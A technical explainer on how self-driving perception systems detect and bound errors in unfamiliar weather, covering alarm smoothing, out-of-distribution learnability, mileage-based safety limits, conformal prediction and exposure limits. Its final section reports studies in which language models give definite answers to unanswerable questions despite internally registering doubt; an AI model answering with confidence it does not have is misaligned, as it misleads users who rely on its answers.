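At 10 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be true, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050 frames, which would still mean a false alarm roughly every 105 seconds. Real detectors would probably do worse, because this example assumes that the detector catches 95% of harmful errors, while published figures mostly measure how well detectors catch unfamiliar images.

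A car can't brake for a false alarm every two seconds, so engineers smooth the alarms over time. Suppose the monitor issues a warning only when at least 5 of the last 10 frames have triggered an alarm. If false alarms in different frames are independent, false warnings fall from one every two seconds to about one an hour. A real problem that lasts a second or more will still almost certainly trigger a warning.

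Assuming that false alarms are independent across frames makes smoothing look far more effective than it is. Frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same street, so if a bridge's shadow looks strange in one frame, it probably looks strange in the next ten. If false alarms come in unbroken runs of 10 seconds, a 5% rate means one run every 200 seconds, and smoothing removes none of them.

Smoothing also delays the warning. The monitor needs about half a second to collect five alarms, and a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres in that time. In the earlier example of a pedestrian on a wet street, the car had three quarters of a second before it had to brake. A problem that lasts only three frames, such as a burst of spray or a flash of sun between two buildings, never produces a warning.

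Fog and steady snow last for minutes, so the trade-off is usually worth it. A monitor could average its scores over half a minute to pick up thin fog that can't be detected in any single frame. For glare and spray, the car may need a rule that acts sooner but more gently, such as easing off the accelerator after two alarms instead of braking after five.

### When detection can be learned

Better detectors could reduce the false alarms, but any detector is limited in what it can learn from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if, as the number of familiar training examples grows, an algorithm's average error approaches the lowest that its class of models can achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They use "out-of-distribution" to mean classes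 that are absent from the training data, so their theorems apply to weather only by analogy, with foggy images treated as the new class.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images can be any pair, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial class of models. The main obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. Suppose a certain hazy view makes up 10% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. A detector that accepts it gets 40% of the unfamiliar images wrong, and one that rejects it gets 10% of the familiar images wrong. If fewer than one image in five is unfamiliar, accepting makes fewer errors overall, and otherwise rejecting does. The training set contains only familiar images, so a detector can't learn from it, however large it is, either the 40% or how common unfamiliar images will be.

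Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection across all pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 2-megapixel colour images has about 15 million digits, so the guarantee has no practical value.

They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. With only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each one, a single model can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Detection can also be learnable when a clear gap separates familiar from unfamiliar data.

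In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) analyzed the case where every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from the familiar data. A detector can then accept only inputs within that distance of a training example. It will reject every unfamiliar input, and false alarms will become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. However, the number of examples needed may be impossible to state in advance unless the familiar region has a known maximum size. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that, without a gap, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not always enough to make detection learnable, even under a looser standard that doesn't require stating this number in advance.

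Both sets of results concern guarantees over a whole family of possible distributions, so a particular detector can still work well on particular weather. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images still matters for weather, because fog thickens continuously from clear air and leaves no gap. ACDC's bad weather does leave one, because all of it is intense. That may be part of why detectors score almost 100 on ACDC and so much less in thin computed fog.

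### Measuring the weather directly

A car can estimate visibility in metres instead of inferring fog from how odd its images look. In the fog model for cameras, the brightness difference between a lane marking and the road is multiplied by exp(−a × d) at distance d, where a is the fog's extinction coefficient. If the difference for a marking at 60 metres is 0.3 times that for a similar marking at 20 metres, then exp(−40a) = 0.3, so a is about 0.03 per metre and the meteorological optical range (MOR) is about 100 metres. Worn paint or a wet patch would distort the estimate, so the software should combine many markings and other objects.

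Unlike an OOD score, visibility can be converted directly into a safe speed. Suppose the perception system can detect an obstacle only if at least 10% of the obstacle's contrast remains. At an MOR of 100 metres, it can then detect obstacles up to 77 metres away. If the system reacts in three quarters of a second and the car can brake at 4.5 m/s² on the wet road, it can stop within that distance from about 52 mph.

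A car could measure falling snow with little extra work by counting the lidar points that snow produces close to the sensor in every scan, as CADC does to grade its drives. Spray, dust and exhaust fumes would also raise the count, which is acceptable if the goal is to measure clutter in the lidar data. A sudden drop in the total number of points could mean that the sensor's window is covered, though an open field would have a similar effect.

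Wiper speed is a cruder signal. It indicates how much water is landing on the windscreen, including spray on a dry day, but it doesn't detect fog or show whether a roof sensor is dirty. Weather reports can warn of bad weather before the car sets out, but they cover a whole district and may be an hour old, so they are better for deciding whether to begin a trip than whether to brake.

Engineers can check these measures against an instrument, which is a major advantage over learned scores. If the car estimates 100 metres of visibility and a roadside sensor measures 60, the car's estimate is 40 metres too high. Engineers have no such check for an OOD score of 0.7. The measures are also less likely to fail at the same time as the driving network if they come from a different sensor, which Tesla's camera-based monitor does not have.

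Before a car can use the weather to judge whether its perception is working, engineers have to measure how the detector performs at each level of fog or snow and store the results in the car. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* gathers such measurements by editing fog, rain and light into recordings of the same traffic, choosing each new setting to resolve the most uncertainty about where the detector fails. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes giving the detector a different confidence threshold in each weather condition. In fog, the car might accept a pedestrian detection with a score of 0.3 that it would ignore in sunshine, but it would also accept more false detections.

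Direct measures cover only the conditions that engineers anticipated. A visibility estimate won't react to a cracked lens, and a snow count won't react to smoke that the lidar barely registers. A learned detector might flag either one without needing a list of possible faults. Its false alarms would be less of a problem in a car that already measures fog, snow and rain directly, because engineers could set the detector's threshold high enough to ignore ordinary bad weather.

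## Limits on the error rate in weather not yet met

A detector of unfamiliar input can signal that the weather is new, but it can't set an upper limit on how often the car will make a serious error in that weather. Setting one requires either test miles in that weather or an assumption linking it to weather the car has already driven in.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a car makes a serious error with probability p in each mile of snow, independently of every other mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

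(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

If a system drives n miles without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n per mile, because at any higher rate an error-free record would have been less than 5% likely. After 50,000 error-free miles in snow, the limit is 60 errors per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but 50,000 miles are too few to show that. A single error in those miles would have raised the limit to 95 per million.

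Showing that the error rate is below 1 per million miles takes 3 million miles without an error. Ten test cars that each drive 100 snowy miles a day, 60 days a winter, would need 50 winters to cover that distance.

Assuming that the miles are independent makes the record look stronger than it is. If the 50,000 miles came from 40 storms, and some storms produce a kind of slush that blinds the car while others don't, the company has in effect run 40 trials. A clean record then shows only that fewer than about 7% of storms are the dangerous kind.

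If the 50,000 miles are split equally over ten snow conditions, such as wet flakes at night or blowing powder in low sun, each condition has 5,000 error-free miles and a limit of 600 errors per million miles. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, the company can allow each only a 0.5% chance, which raises the limits to about 1,060 per million. To show a rate below 1 per million in every condition, it would need 30 million error-free miles in total, or 53 million for joint confidence.

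The overall limit of 60 per million still holds if the cars later meet the ten conditions in the same proportions as in the tests. Otherwise, the limit after a clean record becomes

(3/n) × the largest value of (share of service miles / share of test miles)

because the worst case that fits the record puts all the errors in the condition whose share has grown most. In the earlier example of a harsh winter, heavy snow rose from 1% of test miles to 10% of service miles. Had the 50,000 test miles been clean, the limit for that winter would have been 600 per million. If the tests had included no heavy snow at all, the formula would divide by zero and there would be no limit.

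### Kalra and Paddock's mileage argument

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock took 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the rate for human drivers. They calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The equivalent distances were 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

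Those are the best cases, because they assume a perfect record. If the cars really cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, developers would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone.

Waymo's driverless total has since reached about 270 million miles, so a large company can now cover such distances. But these calculations use one national rate for all weather, and Waymo has reported only tens of thousands of miles in snow.

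One reply is to count less severe events. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes in driverless cars from becoming fatal. It would therefore be enough to compare crash rates, which takes about a million miles, or a year's driving by 100 cars. Thomas (2016) added in the same thread that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. If 2% of human driving is in snow, Bishop's million miles should include 20,000 snowy ones. Those miles alone would show only that the crash rate in snow is below 150 per million miles.

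Near misses are more common still. Suppose that in ordinary weather there are 100 near misses for every crash. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a near miss, the limit is 60 near misses per million miles, which suggests at most 0.6 crashes per million miles. This works only if the ratio is the same in the new weather, and on ice it probably isn't. A car that detects a pedestrian 25 metres ahead at 30 mph can stop with 12 metres to spare on dry asphalt, but on ice it needs 90 metres to stop, so many near misses would become crashes. If there were only two near misses per crash on ice, the limit would be 30 crashes per million miles.

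Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, along with accelerated testing, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. A company can simulate 3 million snowy miles in days, but if the simulator leaves out ice on the lidar's window, only the real miles can put an upper limit on the rate of errors that ice causes. After 50,000 real miles without an error, that limit is still 60 errors per million miles.

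A later post on the same mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the mileage argument leaves out everything known about a car except how far it has driven. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the post's question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that the error rate in snow is 1 per million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes it 100 per million. After 50,000 clean miles, they should be 99.9% sure of the lower rate. But if the fault would make the rate 10 per million, the same miles raise their confidence only to 93%.

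This reasoning is more realistic and can make a modest test much more informative. But the conclusion then depends mostly on the starting figure of 90%, which has to describe the car's performance in snow. The post acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the initial confidence.

### A bound on error after a shift

Learning theory offers another approach, which is to derive a limit for the new weather from performance in the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result for classifiers with two possible answers, such as "road" and "not road":

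error in snow ≤ error in clear weather + ½d + λ

The divergence d compares the two kinds of weather using a family of classifiers, such as all the settings of one neural network. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of clear images and some share of snowy ones. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs, is ½d. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error rates in clear weather and in snow that any single classifier in the family achieves.

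Suppose the trained classifier is wrong on 2% of clear images. The pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between clear and snowy images disagrees on 1% of clear images and 25% of snowy ones, so ½d is the difference, 24 points. The classifier with the lowest combined error is wrong on 1% of clear images and 3% of snowy ones, so λ is the sum, 4 points. The trained classifier's error in snow is then at most 2 + 24 + 4 = 30%.

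The proof compares the trained classifier with the best joint one. In snow, the trained classifier can be wrong only where the joint one is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement in snow exceeds their disagreement in clear weather by at most ½d. In clear weather, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the divergence d without labels by training a classifier to tell snowy images from clear ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimate of d. A modern network can tell a snowy street from a clear one almost perfectly, so ½d is close to 100 points and the bound allows any error rate, even if the perception network works well in snow.

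Estimating d from a finite sample adds another term to the bound, which grows with the complexity of the family of classifiers. For a linear classifier with about 1,000 parameters and a million images from each kind of weather, this term alone is 68 percentage points. With a network of millions of parameters, keeping the term at that level would take far more images.

### Why the joint error needs labels from the snow

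Engineers can reduce the divergence by training a network to compute features that look alike in clear weather and snow. But that may increase λ, and they can't measure λ without labels.

To see why, suppose that in both kinds of weather 10% of images show a smooth, pale strip beside the lane. In clear weather the strip is concrete, and the car can drive on it. In snow, it could be a dusting over the same concrete in one city and packed snow hiding a kerb in another. If the images are identical in both cities, so are the error in clear weather and the divergence. A classifier that labels every strip drivable is always right in the first city, but in the second it is wrong on 10% of snowy images. In the second city λ is 10 points, because no classifier can give the same image two different answers. No one can tell from the unlabelled images which city the car is in.

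*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that quantifying this last term usually requires some labelled data from the new setting. But a company with labelled snow images can measure its detector's error on them directly, without the bound. The bound is mainly useful for making an assumption explicit. Anyone who predicts performance in snow from clear-weather data and unlabelled snow images is assuming that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues regard small λ as the relevant case for adapting a model to new data, and it is plausible for many ordinary objects in light snow.

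Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined which assumptions could make learning succeed without labels from the new setting. Without any such assumption, no method can reliably find the best classifier for that setting.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for almost any model by checking the model's errors on a separate set of labelled examples. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and engineers record the size of its error in 99 calibration scenes. If the 90th smallest error is 2 metres, they report the network's estimate for a new scene plus or minus 2 metres. This range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90%.

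If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. The guarantee requires the scenes to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 scenes is equally probable. A batch of clear scenes followed by a snowy one doesn't meet this condition.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all scenes. If 5% of scenes are foggy, the range could contain the true distance in 94.7% of clear scenes and in none of the foggy ones, and still contain it in 90% of scenes overall.

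Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to covariate shift. Their version weights each calibration scene by

w(x) = probability of input x in the new setting / probability of x in the calibration data

Suppose the calibration set has 900 clear scenes and 100 snowy ones, and the car moves to a city where half the scenes are snowy. A range of ±2 metres contains the true distance in 95% of clear scenes and 45% of snowy ones. That averages 90% in the calibration set but only 70% in the new city. The weighted method counts each snowy scene 5 times and each clear scene 0.56 times. It might then give a range of ±6 metres, which contains the true distance in 99% of clear scenes and 81% of snowy ones, an average of 90% in the new city.

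Weighting makes the result less certain, because a few scenes now have a large influence on it. A common estimate of the effective number of scenes is (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 360 instead of 1,000. Worst-case guarantees can weaken much more. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weight is about 21 for a small group of inputs and about 0.99 for the rest. A bound based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller. The limit after clean test miles has the same weakness because it is also multiplied by the largest ratio of shares.

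Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, aiming for prediction intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time. Intervals from ordinary conformal prediction did so 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time after one. With the correct weights, coverage after the shift was 90.8%. The team knew the weights because it had created the shift. A developer would have to estimate them from images, which is much harder.

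### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limited the damage when nobody knows the right weights. Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the true value. They proved that the loss of coverage is at most

Σ wᵢDᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here the wᵢ are weights between 0 and 1 that engineers fix before seeing the data. Dᵢ measures how much the probabilities change if calibration scene i and the new scene swap places. It is 0 if the scenes come from the same distribution, and 1 if they come from distributions as different as clear weather and a whiteout.

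Suppose the new scene is snowy, the 1,000 calibration scenes are the same, and D is 1 for the 900 clear scenes and 0 for the 100 snowy ones. If all the weights are 1, the possible loss is 900/1,001, or about 90 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees practically nothing. Reducing the weight of the clear scenes to 0.01 cuts the possible loss to 9/110, or about 8 points. A weight of zero removes the loss, but then the engineers are calibrating on only the 100 snowy scenes.

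The bound also holds if D compares only the sizes of the network's errors instead of whole images, and it can then be much tighter. If snow changes every image but leaves the network's errors unchanged, coverage doesn't fall. But measuring the errors in snow requires labelled images of snow.

The losses can be large in practice. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, used a classifier of everyday photographs that returns a set of possible labels, calibrated so that the set includes the right one 90% of the time. They then tested it on 15 kinds of artificial image damage, including fog. These are the averages:

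| Damage | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, estimated weights | Coverage, their best method | Labels in the set, their best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 78.7% | 84.0% | 94.8% | 29 |
| Medium | 58.7% | 71.7% | 93.5% | 123 |
| Severe | 29.8% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 266 |

Estimating the weights from unlabelled images recovered only part of the loss. Correia and Louizos did much better with a method that adjusts the calibration data to match the pattern of scores on the damaged images. But when the damage was severe, the method's prediction sets contained an average of 266 of the 1,000 possible labels. Even calibrating on correctly labelled images with the same damage produced sets averaging 339 labels. Sets this large can satisfy the guarantee, but they give a car very little information about what an object is.

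### Reweighting without any snow

All the weighted methods need some snow in the calibration data. If half the scenes in the new city are snowy and none of the calibration scenes are, the weight for snow is 0.5/0, which is undefined. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that any kind of input possible in the new setting was also possible in calibration. *KMM-CP* (2026), which presents a newer way to estimate the weights, states the same requirement.

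Software that estimates weights may still report an error range. Suppose it trains a classifier to distinguish calibration images from images of the new city, and gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. Among 1,000 clear scenes, it gives a weight of 40 to each of the 20 with pale skies and light concrete, and about 0.2 to each of the rest. If the network's distance errors are below 1.5 metres in nearly all of those 20, the software may report a range of ±1.5 metres. That guarantee applies to pale, overcast days, and the errors in real snow might be 6 metres.

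The effective number of scenes would have fallen to about 31, which should warn the engineers. The full formula also gives weight to the new scene and treats its error as infinite. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, the 90% range becomes infinitely wide. That range is correct for a snowstorm absent from the data, but a car can't use it to decide when to brake.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

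Some methods estimate a model's error rate on new images without labels, but they don't guarantee an upper limit on it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called average thresholded confidence. The method uses labelled images from the old setting to find the confidence threshold below which the share of images equals the model's error rate. For instance, if a network is wrong on 8% of clear images, the threshold is the confidence that 8% of clear images fall below, say 0.7. If 22% of unlabelled snowy images fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate in snow is 22%.

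The method worked well on many shifts. On new photographs of the 1,000 familiar ImageNet classes, the better of its two versions estimated accuracy with an average error of only 0.8 percentage points. But when the test images showed new varieties of a familiar class, such as an animal breed absent from training, the average error was 7 to 18 points. None of the tests used driving images.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of estimating accuracy works for every shift. Accuracy on new data can be determined only if the labelled old data, the unlabelled new data and the assumptions about the shift together fix the probability of each answer for each new image. The following example has the same structure as one in their proof.

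Suppose a simple classifier labels tall roadside shapes as people and squat ones as objects. In clear weather, 800 of 1,000 shapes are people, of whom 720 look tall and 80 squat. The other 200 are objects, of which 40 look tall and 160 squat. The classifier is wrong on 120 shapes, or 12%. In snow, the share of squat shapes rises from 24% to 45%. At least three explanations fit the unlabelled images:

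| What changed in snow | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Fewer people are out, but people and objects look as they did before | 15% |
| Squat shapes are more common, but each shape is as likely to be a person as before | 18% |
| Just as many people are out, but heavy coats and umbrellas make more of them look squat | 33% |

The first explanation is label shift and the second is covariate shift. If the third is correct, the classifier misses 36% of the people, compared with 10% in clear weather. An estimate that assumes label shift or covariate shift would then be badly wrong, and more unlabelled images would not correct it.

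Confidence-based estimates could also predict fewer errors in bad weather than in clear weather when the network actually makes more. This could happen if the network is less uncertain about bad-weather images than clear ones, as in Schmidt and colleagues' tests.

### A miss limit for each kind of weather

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* applies a relative of conformal prediction directly to object detection in bad weather. Conformal risk control chooses the highest confidence threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects below a chosen limit. With n labelled calibration images, the rule is

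(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 allows for the detector missing everything in the next image. With a limit of 20% and 101 calibration images, the observed share must be at most 19.2%.

The team tested an existing detector, YOLOv8x, without retraining it, on DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, with about 200 to 250 usable images of each. With one threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in all of them, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

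Night was much harder. On BDD100K, a detector using a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car can't drive with that many false alarms, so the guarantee is of little practical use at night. No threshold can reduce misses below 11 to 18%, because the detector doesn't find those objects even at its lowest confidence setting.

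These results are good evidence that the method's guarantee holds in practice when engineers have labelled images from the right weather. But the guarantee is weak, because it holds only on average over images within one condition. The car also has to know which condition it is in, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. By the rule above, even a detector that misses nothing in calibration can't get a limit below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million would need about a million labelled images from each kind of weather.

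The team has since proposed a different rule, which keeps a box if the probability that it is real is high enough to justify the false alarms. They fitted these probabilities on BDD100K's driving images. In DAWN's fog images, about 17% of the boxes with a predicted 9% chance of being real were real. The rule would therefore discard some boxes it should keep. The team plans to test recalibrating it for each condition, which again requires labelled fog images.

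### Limiting exposure

A company can also reduce the risk from unfamiliar weather by spending less time in it. The total risk is

total risk = Σ (time in condition w × failure rate in condition w)

and miles can replace time if the failure rate is per mile. Suppose that out of every million miles, a fleet drives 950,000 in clear weather with 1 serious error per million miles, 45,000 in light snow with 10 per million, and 5,000 in heavy snow with 2,000 per million, or 1 in 500. The expected number of errors is 0.95 + 0.45 + 10 = 11.4. Heavy snow accounts for 0.5% of the miles and 88% of the errors.

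If the company excludes heavy snow from the ODD, the total could fall to 1.4, but only if the cars are never in heavy snow. Suppose a car would otherwise drive in heavy snow for 40 minutes each storm. If it takes 4 minutes to recognise the storm and another 4 to find a safe place to stop, a fifth of that exposure remains.

| What the cars do | Heavy-snow miles per million | Expected errors per million miles |
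|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 5,000 | 11.4 |
| Miss half the storms, leave the others after 8 minutes | 3,000 | 7.4 |
| Miss 1 storm in 20, leave the others after 8 minutes | 1,200 | 3.8 |
| Leave every storm after 8 minutes | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| Never enter heavy snow | 0 | 1.4 |

The third row assumes that a missed storm is no more dangerous than any other. If the conditions that hide a storm from the monitor also hide pedestrians from the perception system, the failure rate in missed storms could be 1 in 100 miles. Even with the average rate for heavy snow unchanged, the total would rise from 3.8 to 5.4. Stopping also carries some risk. If the fleet meets 500 storms per million miles and one stop in 1,000 leads to a collision, stopping would add 0.5 errors per million miles.

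Limiting exposure is most useful when the failure rate is unknown. With no test miles in heavy snow, the company can't rule out an error in every mile. But if it limits such driving to 1 mile in a million, heavy snow can add at most about 1 error per million miles, however badly the cars perform. None of the other methods gives a limit for weather absent from the data.

Once there are some test miles, the effects of the two approaches multiply. After 500 test miles in heavy snow without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 6,000 per million miles. At that rate, the expected number of errors is 30 over the original 5,000 miles, but only 7.2 over the 1,200 miles that remain in the third row. Cutting exposure to a quarter lowers the limit on expected errors as much as driving four times as many error-free test miles.

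Testing whether cars leave a storm in time is also much easier than measuring how often they crash in it. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails to leave in time in fewer than 1 storm in 20, a company needs to test it in 59 storms without a failure. A safety driver could be on board throughout, and a roadside visibility sensor could establish when the car should have stopped. But the 59 storms have to represent the ones the cars will meet later. If they all bring heavy snow with large, wet flakes, the result doesn't cover freezing rain, which may coat the road with ice while leaving the view clear.

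## Which lessons carry over to other AI systems

Engineers who deal with weather in driving perception have advantages that may be missing for other AI systems. Weather has a physical cause, engineers can measure its severity with independent instruments, forecasts often predict it, radar still works in fog, and a car can often stop. The table gives the nearest equivalents for a model that finds tumours in images of tissue, a language model that answers questions, and a software agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser).

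| Advantage with weather | Tissue-image model | Language model | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical cause | Stains and scanners | Rarely any | Rarely any, though a missing tool is a definite cause |
| Measurable severity | Partly, by comparing scans of the same slide | Time since training, for outdated facts only | None in general |
| Independent instruments and forecasts | Records of equipment and planned changes | A calendar or a search engine | Network and access logs |
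| Another kind of sensor | A different laboratory test | A trusted database | A question to the person in charge |
| Safe stop | Refer the slide to a pathologist | Decline to answer | Stop and ask, unless the task is half done |

Variation in tissue images is the closest parallel to weather in driving. Laboratories stain tissue before scanning it, and both the stain and the scanner vary between hospitals. Researchers can scan the same slide on two machines, which isolates the scanner's effect more cleanly than comparing two drives down the same street isolates the effect of snow.

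Stopping is often easier for AI systems outside driving, because a language model can answer "I don't know" without blocking traffic as a stopped car might. The difficulty is recognising when to stop. Engineers can test a detector at visibilities of 50 and 100 metres and make a reasonable guess about 75, but questions about tax law and chemistry can't be ordered on a similar scale. The change from answerable to unanswerable can also be abrupt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram. The answer is a simple multiplication if the question includes the dog's weight, but leaving out those few words makes the question unanswerable.

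### Shifts across hospitals, regions and time

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which conditions change between training and use. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four of them.

| Task | What changes | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
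| Classifying land use from satellites, worst region | Year | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing computer code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

In the wheat and land-use experiments, the team kept the test images the same and added data from the new setting to the training set. As in the camera experiments on snow, this rules out the explanation that the new images were simply harder.

The comparison can also show that distribution shift isn't the cause of a performance gap. Koh and colleagues examined models that predict whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups didn't reduce the disparities. The team suggests that the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

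The team chose datasets with large performance drops, so these four are not typical. It left out a test of object recognition in driving images from new locations because performance did not drop appreciably. Michaelis and colleagues found that snow and darkness did lower detection scores on images from the same driving collection.

Koh and colleagues tested three training methods meant to make models less sensitive to a change of setting, but the methods helped little. In detecting tumours, all three did worse than ordinary training, with accuracies of 59.5 to 68.4%. The clearest success was in detecting toxic online comments, where giving more weight to the group the model did worst on raised accuracy for that group from 56 to 70%.

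Some of the shifts outside driving are concept shifts. The same stretch of DNA can bind a protein in one type of cell and not in another, and doctors can change the definition of a diagnosis. More data from the old setting can't correct for either.

### Predicting accuracy after a shift

Developers would need far less data from a new setting if a model's accuracy in familiar conditions predicted its accuracy there. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* by plotting the accuracy of more than 3,000 models before a shift against their accuracy afterwards. They used a scale on which 50% is 0, 84% is about 1 and 98% is about 2. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For artificial fog, the line accounted for 99% of the variation between models.

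If fog lowers every model's score by 1 on this scale, a model with 84% accuracy on clear images falls to 50%, while one with 98% falls only to about 85%. Improving a model's accuracy in clear weather would therefore improve it in fog too. The lidar results fit this pattern, since five detectors ranked in almost the same order in real fog as in clear weather.

Estimating the line that relates models' accuracy before and after a shift normally takes labelled data from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate it without those labels, using how often pairs of models give the same answer before and after the shift. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows a similar one.

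The most worrying exception is the tumour dataset. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. The best results show that the new hospital's images were readable, but nobody could have used scores from the familiar hospitals to pick out the good models. A physical cause therefore doesn't guarantee that a shift will be predictable. Miller and colleagues also found weaker relationships for some artificial image noise and for one version of a test on wildlife photographs.

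*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy elsewhere can even reverse when training labels contain errors and the images contain irrelevant features. A model can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which may raise its score on familiar data and lower it elsewhere. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods that estimate accuracy without labels also failed when the groups in the data were defined by a strong but misleading association, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. Testing within one class at a time removed the association, and the failure disappeared.

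### Whether larger pretrained models changed this

In the Swiss camera tests, large pretrained encoders removed most of the loss seen in models from 2021. Results in medicine are more mixed. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large models pretrained on tissue images and found wide variation in how strongly the hospital affected them. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the hospital could be identified from the features of nine of the ten with 93 to 99% accuracy. It also describes a later comparison of 20 models, in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

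If most of the tumour slides in a training set come from one hospital, a model can learn to treat that hospital's stain as a sign of cancer. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) gradually strengthened this kind of association and found that it affected predictions for whole slides. A standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals did not help consistently.

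*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports better results from directly using the physical cause of the shift. The method trains a model to give similar features to images of the same tissue made with different stains and scanners. It needs no diagnoses, because the images are known to show the same tissue, and it improved every model tested. The study also cites an experiment in which neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness to a change of scanner, so a larger model is a doubtful substitute for this training.

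For data in tables, such as credit and health records, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that performance fell under every type of shift and pretraining it tested. The drop was often small, averaging only about 2 points of AUROC even for the worst type of pretraining.

Better scores may also reflect broader training data. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that older tests of unfamiliar images have become less challenging for models trained on huge web datasets, and that how far these models generalise remains underexplored. It is similarly unclear how far the encoders in the camera tests generalise.

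### Questions and tasks beyond a model's competence

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Model size had almost no effect on how often the models declined to answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. Some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish unsolvable problems from solvable ones but often fail to decline them. Similarly, the car in the San Antonio flood detected the water but drove into it.

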